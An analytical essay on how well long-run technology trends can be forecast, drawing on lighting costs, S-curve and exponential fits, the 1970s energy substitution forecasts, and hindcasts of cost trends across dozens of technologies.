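# Can long-run trends in the intelligence, autonomy and interdependence of technology be predicted?

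## What is being predicted, and what would count as success

Technology forecasting means predicting what tools and machines will be able to do, and when. Most forecasts cover one product over a few years. Some writers make the much larger claim that technology as a whole becomes more intelligent, autonomous and interdependent over decades and centuries, and does so regularly enough for people to project the trend forward, as a doctor does with a child's growth chart. Critics reply that invention, accident and human choice make such forecasts useless beyond the short term.

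The futurist John Smart runs the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a nonprofit devoted to the larger claim. According to the foundation's *How ASF Benefits You*, its main goal is to promote better observation and measurement of technology's accelerating intelligence, interdependence and autonomy, among other qualities. The statement presupposes the acceleration and gives no unit for any of these properties, so anyone who wants to test the claim must first choose units.

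### Three properties and their proxies

Technological intelligence is the range and difficulty of the problems that machines can solve. It can't be measured directly, so researchers use proxies, which are measurable quantities they hope will track it. The most familiar is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a system gets right. Benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, but they cover only the problems somebody thought to include. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so they level off once the test is too easy, even if the machines keep improving. Another proxy is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon has no upper limit, but it leaves out work that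 can't be scored clearly, and a 50% success rate is too low for most employers to leave a worker unsupervised.

Technological autonomy is how much a machine can do, or is allowed to do, without human direction. Capacity and permission often differ. An airliner may be able to land itself even though the rules require a pilot at the controls, while a thermostat needs no approval to act but can do very little. One proxy for capacity is the time or distance a machine runs between human interventions, though an hour of driving on an empty motorway is much easier than an hour in a city centre. One proxy for permission is the share of decisions that take effect without a person's approval. This measure gives trivial and serious decisions equal weight, and it counts a decision as approved even if the person clicked "approve" without reading.

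Interdependence is how far technologies, and the people who use them, need one another to work. A candle works in an empty field, whereas a light bulb needs a power station, a wire and a company to supply the electricity. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, in *Seven centuries of energy services*, attribute Britain's cheap light to innovations in appliances, fuels, infrastructures and institutions together, which means that much of the fall in price came with greater dependence. Network links, such as those between connected devices or trading partners, are easy to count, but a count treats a link whose loss would be a nuisance the same as one whose loss would close a hospital. A better measure would be how much stops working when one part fails, though the data for it come mostly from accidents.

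### Direction, rate, date and form

A forecast can be about a direction, a rate, a date or a particular form, and artificial light illustrates the differences. The economist William Nordhaus chose lighting for *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* because the service, illumination, stays the same while the devices change completely.

Light has become cheaper over time. In Britain, a million lumen-hours, about what an old 60-watt bulb gives in 1,100 hours, cost around £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in 2000 prices, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*. A prediction of only the direction, that light would get cheaper, would have been right over the long run but of very little use to a candlemaker.

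The rate of a trend is how fast it moves. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* measures progress by how much light a 60-hour week of hard labour would buy. In 1900 it bought ten days of continuous bright light, in 1920 more than five months, and in 1990 ten years. The amount rose throughout, but the rate varied widely, with a doubling about every five years until 1920 and about every fifteen from then until 1990. A couple of years later, compact fluorescent bulbs had increased the amount more than fivefold again.

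Predicting a date requires both a rate and a threshold, and the choice of threshold can matter as much as the rate. In *The Case for a National Research Program on Semiconductor Lighting*, Haitz, Kish and colleagues (2000) set out to show that light-emitting diodes (LEDs), then mostly indicator lights, could one day light rooms. A white LED lamp cost about $100 per thousand lumens, roughly 300 times the 33 cents for an ordinary bulb. The cost of light from red LEDs had been falling tenfold per decade. At that rate, the gap in purchase price would close in about 25 years. At 10% a year, the slowest decline they expected for white LEDs, it would take about 54 years. Their threshold was instead the point at which electricity savings cover the LED lamp's higher price within six years, if it is on twelve hours a day. They expected white LEDs to reach it in 2002.

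Haitz and colleagues also forecast market share, but that forecast is hard to judge even though it has a date and numbers. They predicted that LEDs would supply about 10% of the world's lighting by 2025 if the technology merely evolved, and that semiconductor lamps would supply 55% if a large national research programme produced a breakthrough in efficiency. Jeff Tsao, one of the four, later recalled that government research turned out smaller than they had called for and industry's own research larger than they had expected, so it is unclear which figure to use. The unit also matters. Haitz and colleagues modelled shares of light output, whereas a 2016 article in Optics & Photonics News suggested that nine out of ten *bulbs* could be LEDs within ten years. Counting bulbs gives a long office tube the same weight as a bedside lamp, so one forecast could succeed while the other failed.

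Form is the hardest of the four to predict. Thomas Edison's team tried carbon filaments, moved to platinum and went back to carbon, according to the US Department of Energy. A carbonised cotton thread lasted 14.5 hours in October 1879, and the team later settled on bamboo, which lasted up to 1,200 hours. The team could not say in advance which filament it would use, even though the choice was its own. Tsao (2015), in *Roland Haitz*, a memoir of his co-author, reports that the cost trend in their LED forecast continued and extended to white LEDs. But they had not expected white light to come mainly from phosphors, coatings that convert part of an LED's light to other colours, or screens for televisions and computers to become such an important market. Tsao is assessing his own forecast, though he volunteers what it missed.

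The history of lighting suggests that forecasters can't predict the rate of progress while ignoring the form a technology takes. British candles became less than three times as efficient between 1700 and 1900, and Our World in Data finds that the larger gains came from switching to gas and then to electricity. The overall rate depended on new forms arriving, so anyone who forecasts the rate is implicitly assuming that more will arrive. Smart's foundation accepts part of this argument. It counts computation and technological efficiency among the things that continually advance, and puts the rise and fall of specific technologies in a separate, periodic class.

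A forecast is too loose to test unless it specifies a quantity and a threshold before its date arrives. In 2006, Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* asked respondents to react to a scenario in which, by 2020, software agents would remove human input so completely from "some key activities" that they would create dangers nobody would recognise until it was too late to reverse them. The scenario gives a direction and a date, but it doesn't specify which activities or how completely human input must be removed. Even if 2020 passed and nobody had noticed such a danger, the scenario would not be refuted, because the dangers were supposed to go unrecognised until it was too late.

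### Extrapolation and hindcasting

Extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a pattern found in past data. Testing it by waiting to see what happens takes decades. A hindcast is a quicker test, in which the tester applies the method using only the data up to some past date, then compares the forecast with what followed.

The BBC's figures are enough for a crude retrospective forecast. Suppose an analyst in 1920 knows only that a week's labour bought ten days of light in 1900 and now buys five months, a fifteenfold rise in twenty years. The period from 1920 to 1990 is three and a half times as long, so continuing the trend multiplies the five months by 15^3.5, or about 13,000. The analyst predicts that a week's labour in 1990 will buy some 5,400 years of light. It actually bought ten years, so the forecast got the direction right but was too high by a factor of more than 500.

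Two points are too few to fit a trend, and one failure is weak evidence about the method in general. A serious hindcast covers many technologies and many starting dates, and it includes technologies that made little progress. Those are easy to leave out. Lighting is often used as an example because it became so cheap, and a tester who picks only famous successes will find that optimistic extrapolation does very well.

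### Developmental and contingent processes

If a trend has passed its hindcasts, whether to trust it for another fifty years depends on what is producing it. A developmental process, such as the growth of an embryo, passes through much the same stages each time it runs, while a contingent one depends on particular earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise.

Smart (2009), in *Evo Devo Universe*, explains the difference with identical twins. Their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains differ, but their general appearance, rate of maturing and lifespan are much alike. Smart calls the unpredictable side "evolutionary", using the word more narrowly than most biologists would. One process can have both predictable and unpredictable sides. In lighting, the fall in price might be predictable, like the twins' rate of maturing, and the choice of a bamboo filament unpredictable,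 like their fingerprints.

Extrapolation is justified if a trend is developmental, because the regularity in the data comes from constraints that will still be there next decade, regardless of who invents what. A contingent trend can produce the same smooth curve, but only because its causes happened to persist. Extending that curve may still be the best simple guess, especially over a few years, but it is only a convenience, and the forecaster can't tell from the curve when the causes are about to change.

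The LED cost curve could be read either way. Haitz and colleagues attribute the steady fall in cost to a succession of paying customers. The first to pay extra for efficiency were makers of the high-mounted brake light, which had just become compulsory in cars around 1985. Without that rule, LEDs might have stayed in calculators for another twenty years. Or another buyer might have appeared and costs might have fallen on much the same schedule, as someone who sees technology as developmental would expect. We have only one curve, so we can't tell which would have happened.

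Even if a process is developmental, extending its current trend is not a reliable way to predict it. A baby typically doubles its birth weight in about five months. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would weigh around fourteen tonnes on its fifth birthday. Doctors can forecast children's growth well because they have seen many children grow up and know when growth slows.

Smart proposes to record the number and order of the stages in a developing system's life cycle and use them to predict the next stage. That works for embryos because there are millions of them. The analogy with technology is weaker because technology as a whole has one history on one planet, with partial repeats at best, such as societies that developed without contact with each other. Smart also suggests that predictability may be the most useful way to recognise a developmental process. But if that is the test, we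 would have to predict technology successfully before calling it developmental, so we can't argue that it is predictable because it is developmental.

### Where the idea came from

The American historian Henry Adams put the idea in numbers in the 1900s. In his *A Law of Acceleration*, the world's coal output, counted as useful power, doubles about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, Adams took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for each earlier decade, which gave a plausible 234 for 1835. He was less concerned with the exact rate than with showing that progress was accelerating. For earlier centuries, where he had no such figures, he accepted a doubling time of fifty years, or twenty-five, since "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited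 power. But Burich (1987), in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, recounts that by 1910 Adams was arguing from the physics of dissipating energy that civilisation had already begun to decay. The next famous statement is a single sentence in an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). It recalls a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. It gives no rate or date. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology?*, makes the more concrete claim that the accelerating industrial revolution had outgrown the space and organisation that once made it safe. According to Ulam, von Neumann was mostly right about the events leading to the Second World War, but wrong to expect another calamity almost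 immediately after it.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, an engineer and chip-maker, made a much narrower forecast. The number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and Moore extended the trend for ten years, to about 65,000 components in 1975. His forecast gave a rate and a date for one quantity, so anyone could check it. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil widened it into a "law of accelerating returns" for technology in general. He argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limits, and he later predicted a singularity at around 2045. Smart started a website on the subject in 1999, according to Edge's *John Smart*. He added the comparison with embryos and applied it to the whole universe. In *Humanity Rising*, Smart (2015) expects human foresight to improve greatly once scientists learn to see the universe that way.

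## Growth curves and why early data cannot choose between them

Adams and Moore both extrapolated from a quantity that had been doubling at a steady pace. A forecaster could just as well assume that growth will slow down and stop, or that it will keep speeding up. The formulas for these assumptions can produce almost identical curves over a short stretch of data but very different long-run forecasts.

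### Three formulas

In exponential growth, a quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time:

x = x₀·e^(rt)

Here x is the quantity at time t, x₀ is its value at time zero, e is a constant equal to about 2.718, and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r, so a quantity growing at 7% a year doubles roughly every ten years. The formula assumes constant returns, meaning that each unit of x produces the same amount of new x per year no matter how much there already is. Savings at a fixed interest rate work this way.

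Logistic growth, the S-curve, adds a limit:

x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when x is half of K. The growth rate is r(1 − x/K), so it falls steadily as x approaches the ceiling. Bacteria in a dish grow like this because each new cell leaves less food for the rest.

In hyperbolic growth, growth speeds up growth:

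x = C/(T − t)^a

T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity, C sets the scale, and a is a positive number that sets how steeply x climbs. The growth rate is a/(T − t), so as x grows, the percentage rate rises as well as the amount added. If a is 1 and T is 100 years away, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the one after that 12.5. Some researchers have fitted this curve to world population. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before T, and T is at best a date by which the growth pattern must change.

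The start of a hyperbolic curve is easy to mistake for an exponential. In the same example, the growth rate is 1% a year at the beginning and 1.1% ten years later, a difference that a bad harvest or a revised statistic could hide.

### Estimating the ceiling

Logistic curves have a similar problem, and it matters more because the ceiling is usually what the forecaster wants to know. Two logistic curves can begin as the same exponential even if one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. A logistic curve with current value x and ceiling K falls below its original exponential by the fraction x/K. When x is 1, the first curve is 1% below the exponential and the second is 0.1% below. When x is 10, the gaps are 10% and 1%. A forecaster whose measurements are only accurate to within 10% still can't tell at that point which ceiling is coming, even though the lower curve is only about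 three of its original doubling times from its inflection point.

Even those gaps overstate how easily a forecaster could tell the curves apart, because the forecaster has to estimate the original exponential from the same data. If the original grows 10% a year, for example, an exponential growing 9.6% a year meets the lower curve at both x = 1 and x = 10, and the two never differ by more than 3% in between.

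Modis and Alain Debecker ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data to find out how much data is needed to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve (Modis 1994, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*). Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence (95% in a later article by Modis). But a forecaster can't know that the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling. The rule also covers only the error in fitting a logistic curve, not the error of choosing a logistic curve when the process follows a different one.

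That second error can be arbitrarily large. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quantity that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Even an infinite number of perfect measurements before that point would contain no information about the ceiling. Early sales of a new product can be similarly uninformative, because the first buyers are often enthusiasts, whose behaviour may tell us very little about whether everybody else will want one. Fitting a logistic curve to those sales will still produce a ceiling, but the number comes from the choice of formula.

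The errors also tend to go in one direction, with growth predicted to slow too soon. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the fitted inflection point stayed close to the day of the forecast until the real inflection point arrived. Their real examples show a similar pattern. A paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total, and about a year later the count was at least ten times that. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Others have been predicting an imminent world peak ever since, but oil use reached a record in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Oil is also a favourable case for the method, because the supply is known to be finite.

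Practitioners know about the bias. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that any fitting program will flatten the curve as early and as low as it is allowed to, and recommends making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Modis's own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years. Modis replies that this was within the expected error, which is fair but also shows how wide that error is. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field's methods, some forecasters do not trust any ceiling estimated before the curve's midpoint.

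A careful fit to early data can still be wrong, as one forecast of solar power shows. Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted logistic curves to the world's wind and solar capacity up to 2015 and concluded that the two together would level off at about 1.6 terawatts around 2030, or 1.8 on optimistic assumptions. For solar alone, the fit gave a ceiling of between 314 and 397 gigawatts, with the midpoint already past. Adding a few years of the industry's own forecasts more than doubled that ceiling, to between 665 and 851 gigawatts. On the original curve, solar capacity would have been growing by well under 1% a year by 2025. Solar output grew by about 30% that year, according to the Energy Institute.

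Hansen and colleagues had tested their method on older technologies by fitting curves to hydropower in Europe and nuclear power worldwide, using only data from before 1985. The ceilings they got were within 20% of the eventual figures. However, by their own estimates, hydropower had passed its inflection point in the late 1960s and nuclear power in 1982 or 1983. The test therefore confirms that the method works on the second half of a curve, but solar power turned out to be still in the first half.

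Their main evidence for a ceiling was that growth rates had begun to fall, significantly for wind and after 2010 for solar. A falling growth rate counts against a pure exponential, but it doesn't imply a ceiling. Something that grows by ten units every year forever has a falling percentage growth rate and no ceiling. Rypdal (2017) objected at the time that the global data gave no rational basis for choosing between an exponential and a logistic model. Chalmers' *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* explains that some researchers have stopped trying to estimate the level at which wind and solar will saturate and measure the slope of their growth instead. This gives them a better estimate of the rate but none of the ceiling, which seems a sensible choice. Anyone who fits a logistic curve to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete faces the same choice.

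### Chains of S-curves

Even if a forecaster finds the ceiling for one technology, it may not be the ceiling for the job that technology does, as the move from candles to gas and electric light showed. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) generalises this. It argues that each approach to a problem, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, and that successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth.

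The main evidence comes from computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, spanning electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil explains the basic exponential growth by arguing that better computers help engineers design still better ones. Spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. Kurzweil calls the result a double exponential.

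Even a double exponential is finite on every date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "singularity" to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually by going to infinity, but among the three formulas above only the hyperbolic does that. Kurzweil accepts that there is no mathematical rupture. The dates in his essay come from thresholds. He expects $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains around 2049. Kurzweil points out that the brain estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude without moving these dates much. This holds while growth stays exponential, since with a doubling every year, a hundredfold error shifts the date by less than seven years. But if growth levels off just below the threshold, the delay has no limit, so the date depends on the chain continuing.

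The chain continues only if each new paradigm arrives in time. If computing power doubles every year and a new paradigm comes five years late, computers will be 32 times less powerful than forecast when it arrives. If growth then resumes at the old rate, every later milestone will also come five years late, so the forecaster will have been right about the direction and eventually the rate, but wrong about the dates.

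Each successor must also have a much higher ceiling than the last, which the S-curve shape does not guarantee. If every new ceiling is ten times the previous one and takes equally long to reach, the chain follows an exponential, but if every new paradigm only adds the same amount, the chain climbs in roughly a straight line.

One of Kurzweil's two reasons to expect timely successors is that computing had already changed paradigm at least four times without a halt, but four is a small sample. If each change had an 80% chance of coming in time, four in a row would succeed 41% of the time, and the next four would have the same 41% chance of all succeeding. Computing is also, like lighting, a famous success, so it may not be representative of other technologies.

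The other reason, which Kurzweil gave on Edge, is that people search harder for a successor as the old approach runs out. Money does go into alternatives when the current method stops paying, and in 2001 Kurzweil could list several candidates to follow flat silicon chips, including optical computing, quantum computing and three-dimensional circuits, which the essay treats as the obvious next paradigm. Having many candidates makes it more likely that one will work, but more effort may not produce a successor in time. The world wanted a new source of energy throughout the late twentieth century, yet Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, recalls hearing that industrial fusion power was twenty years away as a student in the mid-1960s, in the mid-1980s and again around 2000.

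### The energy forecasts of the 1970s

Forecasters can avoid having to estimate a ceiling if they pick a quantity whose ceiling they already know. A market share can't exceed 100%. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, built a model of how a new technology replaces an old one on this basis. If f is the new technology's share of the market, then f/(1 − f) is the ratio of new to old, and the model has this ratio growing exponentially:

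ln(f/(1 − f)) = αt + β

The constant α sets the speed of the replacement and β sets when it happens. On a graph of the left-hand side against time, the S-curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend. A product that took 20 years to go from 1% to 10% of its market should reach 50% about 18 years later, and 90% about 18 years after that. Fisher and Pry found that the model fitted a wide variety of replacements very well.

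Energy is harder to model because wood, coal, oil and gas all compete at once. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) extended the model to several competitors. Each source's share rises along one logistic curve and later falls along another. Around its peak, a source gets whatever share the others leave. Marchetti and Nakicenovic tried this on about 300 cases and reported a consistently good fit. A new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, and wars and price shocks seemed to have no lasting effect.

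They also ran a hindcast. Using only the data from 1900 to 1920, the model tracked the next fifty years closely, which is impressive given that they included a depression and a world war. Its largest miss was about seven percentage points, for natural gas. The test wasn't quite blind, because they had worked out the rules for handling several competitors by looking at actual cases, probably including what happened after 1920.

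They predicted a fairly rapid end to coal and a large role for gas. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2007) compared Marchetti's forecast with the shares at the end of the twentieth century. The last column is derived from the Energy Institute's totals for 2025, which the forum user DB2 copied out in *The 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy is now out*.

| Share of world energy | Marchetti's forecast, end of century | Actual, end of century | Actual, 2025 |
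|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | about 25% | about 28% |
| Oil | 25% | about 37% | about 33% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% | about 25% |

Some of the model's national forecasts were stranger, such as the one that oil use in West Germany would virtually disappear by 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wondered what cars would run on.

They were more careful about nuclear power. It had only about 2% of the market in 1977, too little to fit a slope, so they chose a prudent figure of 6% for 2000 and a more optimistic one of 10%. A straight line on their graph from 1% in the early 1970s through 6% in 2000 reaches about 25% in 2025, but the actual share was 5%. Nuclear power's rise ended with the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. They did better on solar energy, which they expected to be negligible for fifty years.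 It is now growing very fast, but in 2025 all renewables apart from hydropower supplied only 6% of the world's energy.

The model did well for fifty years in the hindcast, then failed within about ten years of publication. Devezas and colleagues date the break to the mid-1980s, when the shares of most fuels nearly stopped changing. They quote the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who argues that many forces began to reshape the system after 1973 and that Marchetti was wrong to think nothing could influence it. Knowing that shares can't exceed 100% had not helped much, because a source usually peaks well below that, at a level that depends on when competing sources appear and how fast they grow. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had warned that their model could not predict the introduction of a new technology.

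Defenders of the approach think the competition continued and Marchetti had misidentified the competitors. Devezas and colleagues combine oil and gas into one fuel, since companies often extract them together, and add energy efficiency as a competitor. If the world gets 1.5 times as much economic output from each unit of energy, a fuel with a 45% share counts as 30%, and the other 15 percentage points go to efficiency. With these changes, the logistic pattern reappears. Modis agrees that the classic picture is "unquestionably no longer valid" but combines oil with coal instead, because both pollute heavily. That also produces roughly straight lines, at least since 1965.

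Each grouping is reasonable on its own, but both came after the failure, and they combine oil with different fuels. Five or six fuels can be combined in many ways, and a few combinations will probably give straight lines by luck. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence for either grouping.

Modis also defends logistic growth more generally, as a natural law that holds under "natural circumstances". These include every type of event that occurred during the period of the data, so a rival's new product can't excuse a failed forecast if rivals launched products during that period. Modis (2024) lists wars, ill-conceived government decisions and major technological breakthroughs as things that can push society off a logistic path. But all three occurred many times in the century of data behind Marchetti's curves, so under Modis's own rule they can't excuse what happened to the forecast.

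The new version has at least made predictions we can check. Using data up to 2020, Modis forecast that coal and oil together would supply 337 exajoules in 2022, 332 in 2025 and 233 by 2050. They actually supplied 367 exajoules in 2025, when both were at record highs.

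## How well extrapolation and expert foresight have done when tested

The energy forecasts covered a single market. A hindcast on many technologies is more informative, especially if the testers calculate in advance how much error to expect from each forecast, so they can judge whether a miss is large or small.

### Hindcasting 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation using yearly technology costs. They started with 66 technologies, from transistors and industrial chemicals to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For each one, they chose a past year and used only the latest six years of data available then to forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to twenty years ahead. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process, which gave them 6,391 forecasts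 to check.

Their forecasting rule is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage a year, plus some noise:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If a shortage pushes the cost up by 20%, a forecaster using a trend line expects the cost to return to the line, while one using a random walk forecasts from the higher cost. The random walk forecast starts at the latest cost and continues the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last of the six data points.

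The forecast errors should then have a variance of K²A, where

A = τ + τ²/m

τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. Each future year adds one, so the term grows in proportion to τ, and it would still be there if the forecaster knew the true drift exactly. The second term comes from getting the drift wrong. A forecaster who overestimates the yearly fall by one percentage point repeats the mistake every year, so the error grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ². More data makes this term smaller.

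The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. When it covers more, most of the expected error comes from misjudging the trend, which is the second term. For the imaginary analyst of 1920, who used twenty years of lighting history to forecast seventy years ahead, the first term was 70 and the second was 245.

Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own K to pool steady technologies with erratic ones. The pooled errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a number, θ, for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon.

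They chose 0.63 because it made the overall size of the errors match, so that match is not independent evidence. Averaging the values measured in the separate series gives only about 0.25, which their tests reject. The value of 0.63 may be making up for something else, such as trends that change. The growth of the errors over time is better evidence, since one adjustable number could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons at once.

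The forecasts showed no clear bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, they tended to slightly overestimate the rate of progress. Fitted S-curves usually err in the opposite direction, because they tend to flatten too early.

### A forecast for transistors

The transistor is a good example because its record is fairly long, covering 38 years and therefore 37 yearly changes. The drift is −0.50, which means the cost fell by about 39% a year, and K is 0.24.

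The median forecast for ten years ahead is a fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √12.7 = 0.86 in natural log units. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations each way, or roughly a factor of 6 above or below the median. Correcting for runs of good and bad years widens this to a factor of 10.

| Years ahead | Median fall in cost | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, θ = 0.63 |
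|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148-fold | 26-fold to 840-fold | 14-fold to 1,500-fold |
| 50 | 72 billion-fold | 370 million-fold to 14 trillion-fold | 53 million-fold to 98 trillion-fold |

Transistors improved so fast that an error of a factor of 10 amounts to less than five years of progress. Someone who used this method to predict when transistors would reach a certain price, about ten years ahead, could expect to be right to within about five years. For predictions fifty years ahead, the error in the date grows to about fourteen years either way.

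Dates are much harder to predict for technologies that improve more slowly. Solar panels had a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 in the same data. With the same correction, the 95% range seventeen years ahead is about a factor of 8 either way, slightly narrower than for transistors at ten years. But at 10% a year, the price takes about two decades to fall by a factor of 8. A forecaster could therefore be quite sure that solar panels would get cheaper and still have very little idea when they would reach a given price.

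The fifty-year row also relies on the formula far beyond the range where it has had a serious test. A fifty-year hindcast that starts from six years of data needs a record of at least 56 years, and only one of the 53 series, the one for American milk, is that long.

### What the hindcasts leave out

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear power. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year over the twenty years in their data. They left these technologies out because they wanted to study ones that improve, but they used the whole record to decide which ones those were, which a forecaster in the 1960s couldn't have done. Experts couldn't tell that nuclear power should be excluded, as their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

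The hindcasts therefore can't show that technologies tend to get cheaper, because Farmer and Lafond selected the ones that did. They do test whether costs fall steadily enough to extrapolate, given that they fall. Farmer and Lafond got much the same result when they repeated the analysis with random halves of the 53 technologies, but that doesn't show what would happen if they included the other 13.

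Most of the records are also short, often covering only 15 or 20 years. Roughly three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Those series stop just before the oil shocks of the 1970s, which would have been an interesting test for products made from oil. A few other series contain clear breaks in trend, and the measured errors include the effects of those breaks.

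Falling prices alone can understate technological progress. Television sets, for example, improved enormously while their price fell. The gap between cost and capability is wider for computers, because a transistor is only a component, and we can't infer from its cost which problems a machine containing billions of them can solve. None of the 53 series measures intelligence, autonomy or interdependence. At best, they are evidence that some of the inputs to these properties follow steady trends.

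### Time or production

Moore's law makes cost depend on the calendar. An older rule, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, makes it depend on experience. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = B·x^(−w)

x is cumulative production, B sets the scale and w sets how quickly cost falls. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing. A factory that has made a million panels has found a million chances to waste less silicon.

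Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's formula, which combined time and production, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the final comparison. The choice among the remaining formulas mattered little, since forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

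Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 why the two laws agree. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law makes cost fall exponentially at a rate w × g, which is Moore's law. In the solar panel data in Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and w was 0.380. Their product is 0.121, the same as the rate at which the cost fell. Each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 23%.

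Lafond and colleagues then gave Wright's law a large advantage in hindcasts on 51 products by supplying the actual future production, which no real forecaster would know. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law. Cumulative production is a running total, so a bad year for sales barely changes it, and it tracks the passage of time closely.

Moore's law and Wright's law predict almost equally well, but they imply different causes of progress. If Moore's law describes the cause, progress comes with time, whereas if Wright's law does, progress stops when people stop buying. A government could then speed it up by subsidising production. The steady fall in LED costs fits Wright's law, since LEDs had a succession of paying customers. But cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs may be driving production instead of the other way round. The best test would be technologies whose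 production jumped or collapsed for reasons unrelated to cost, though these are rare in the data. The Second World War provides some. A study of wartime production found that extra demand lowered costs, although a simple exponential trend predicted them about as well.

Both laws need a track record, so neither helps much with a new technology. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) tried to forecast the cost of electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Chinese and Western factories each make the two main commercial types, so a forecaster could use one learning curve for all electrolysers or a separate curve for each of the four combinations of type and region. With one shared curve, building only the first type also lowers the forecast cost of the second, while with separate curves the second stays expensive. Atouife and Jenkins found that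 reasonable choices of this kind lead to widely different forecast costs, and there isn't yet enough history to choose between them.

### Solar and wind, part by part

Even with a long track record, the total cost of a technology can hide what is happening to its parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, collected about 20,000 data points on solar and onshore wind power and forecast the parts separately. They start from the cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's lifetime:

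L = (I·C + O)/Y

I is the investment needed to build the plant, C is the share of I that investors must recover each year, O is the yearly cost of running the plant, and Y is the electricity it produces in a year. I has two parts, the main equipment (solar panels or wind turbines) and everything else, including installation and permits.

The cost of solar panels and the cost of everything else in a solar installation have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of wind installations have not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that these other costs have not fallen because turbines became cheaper partly by becoming bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to put up. Solar panels have stayed about the same size.

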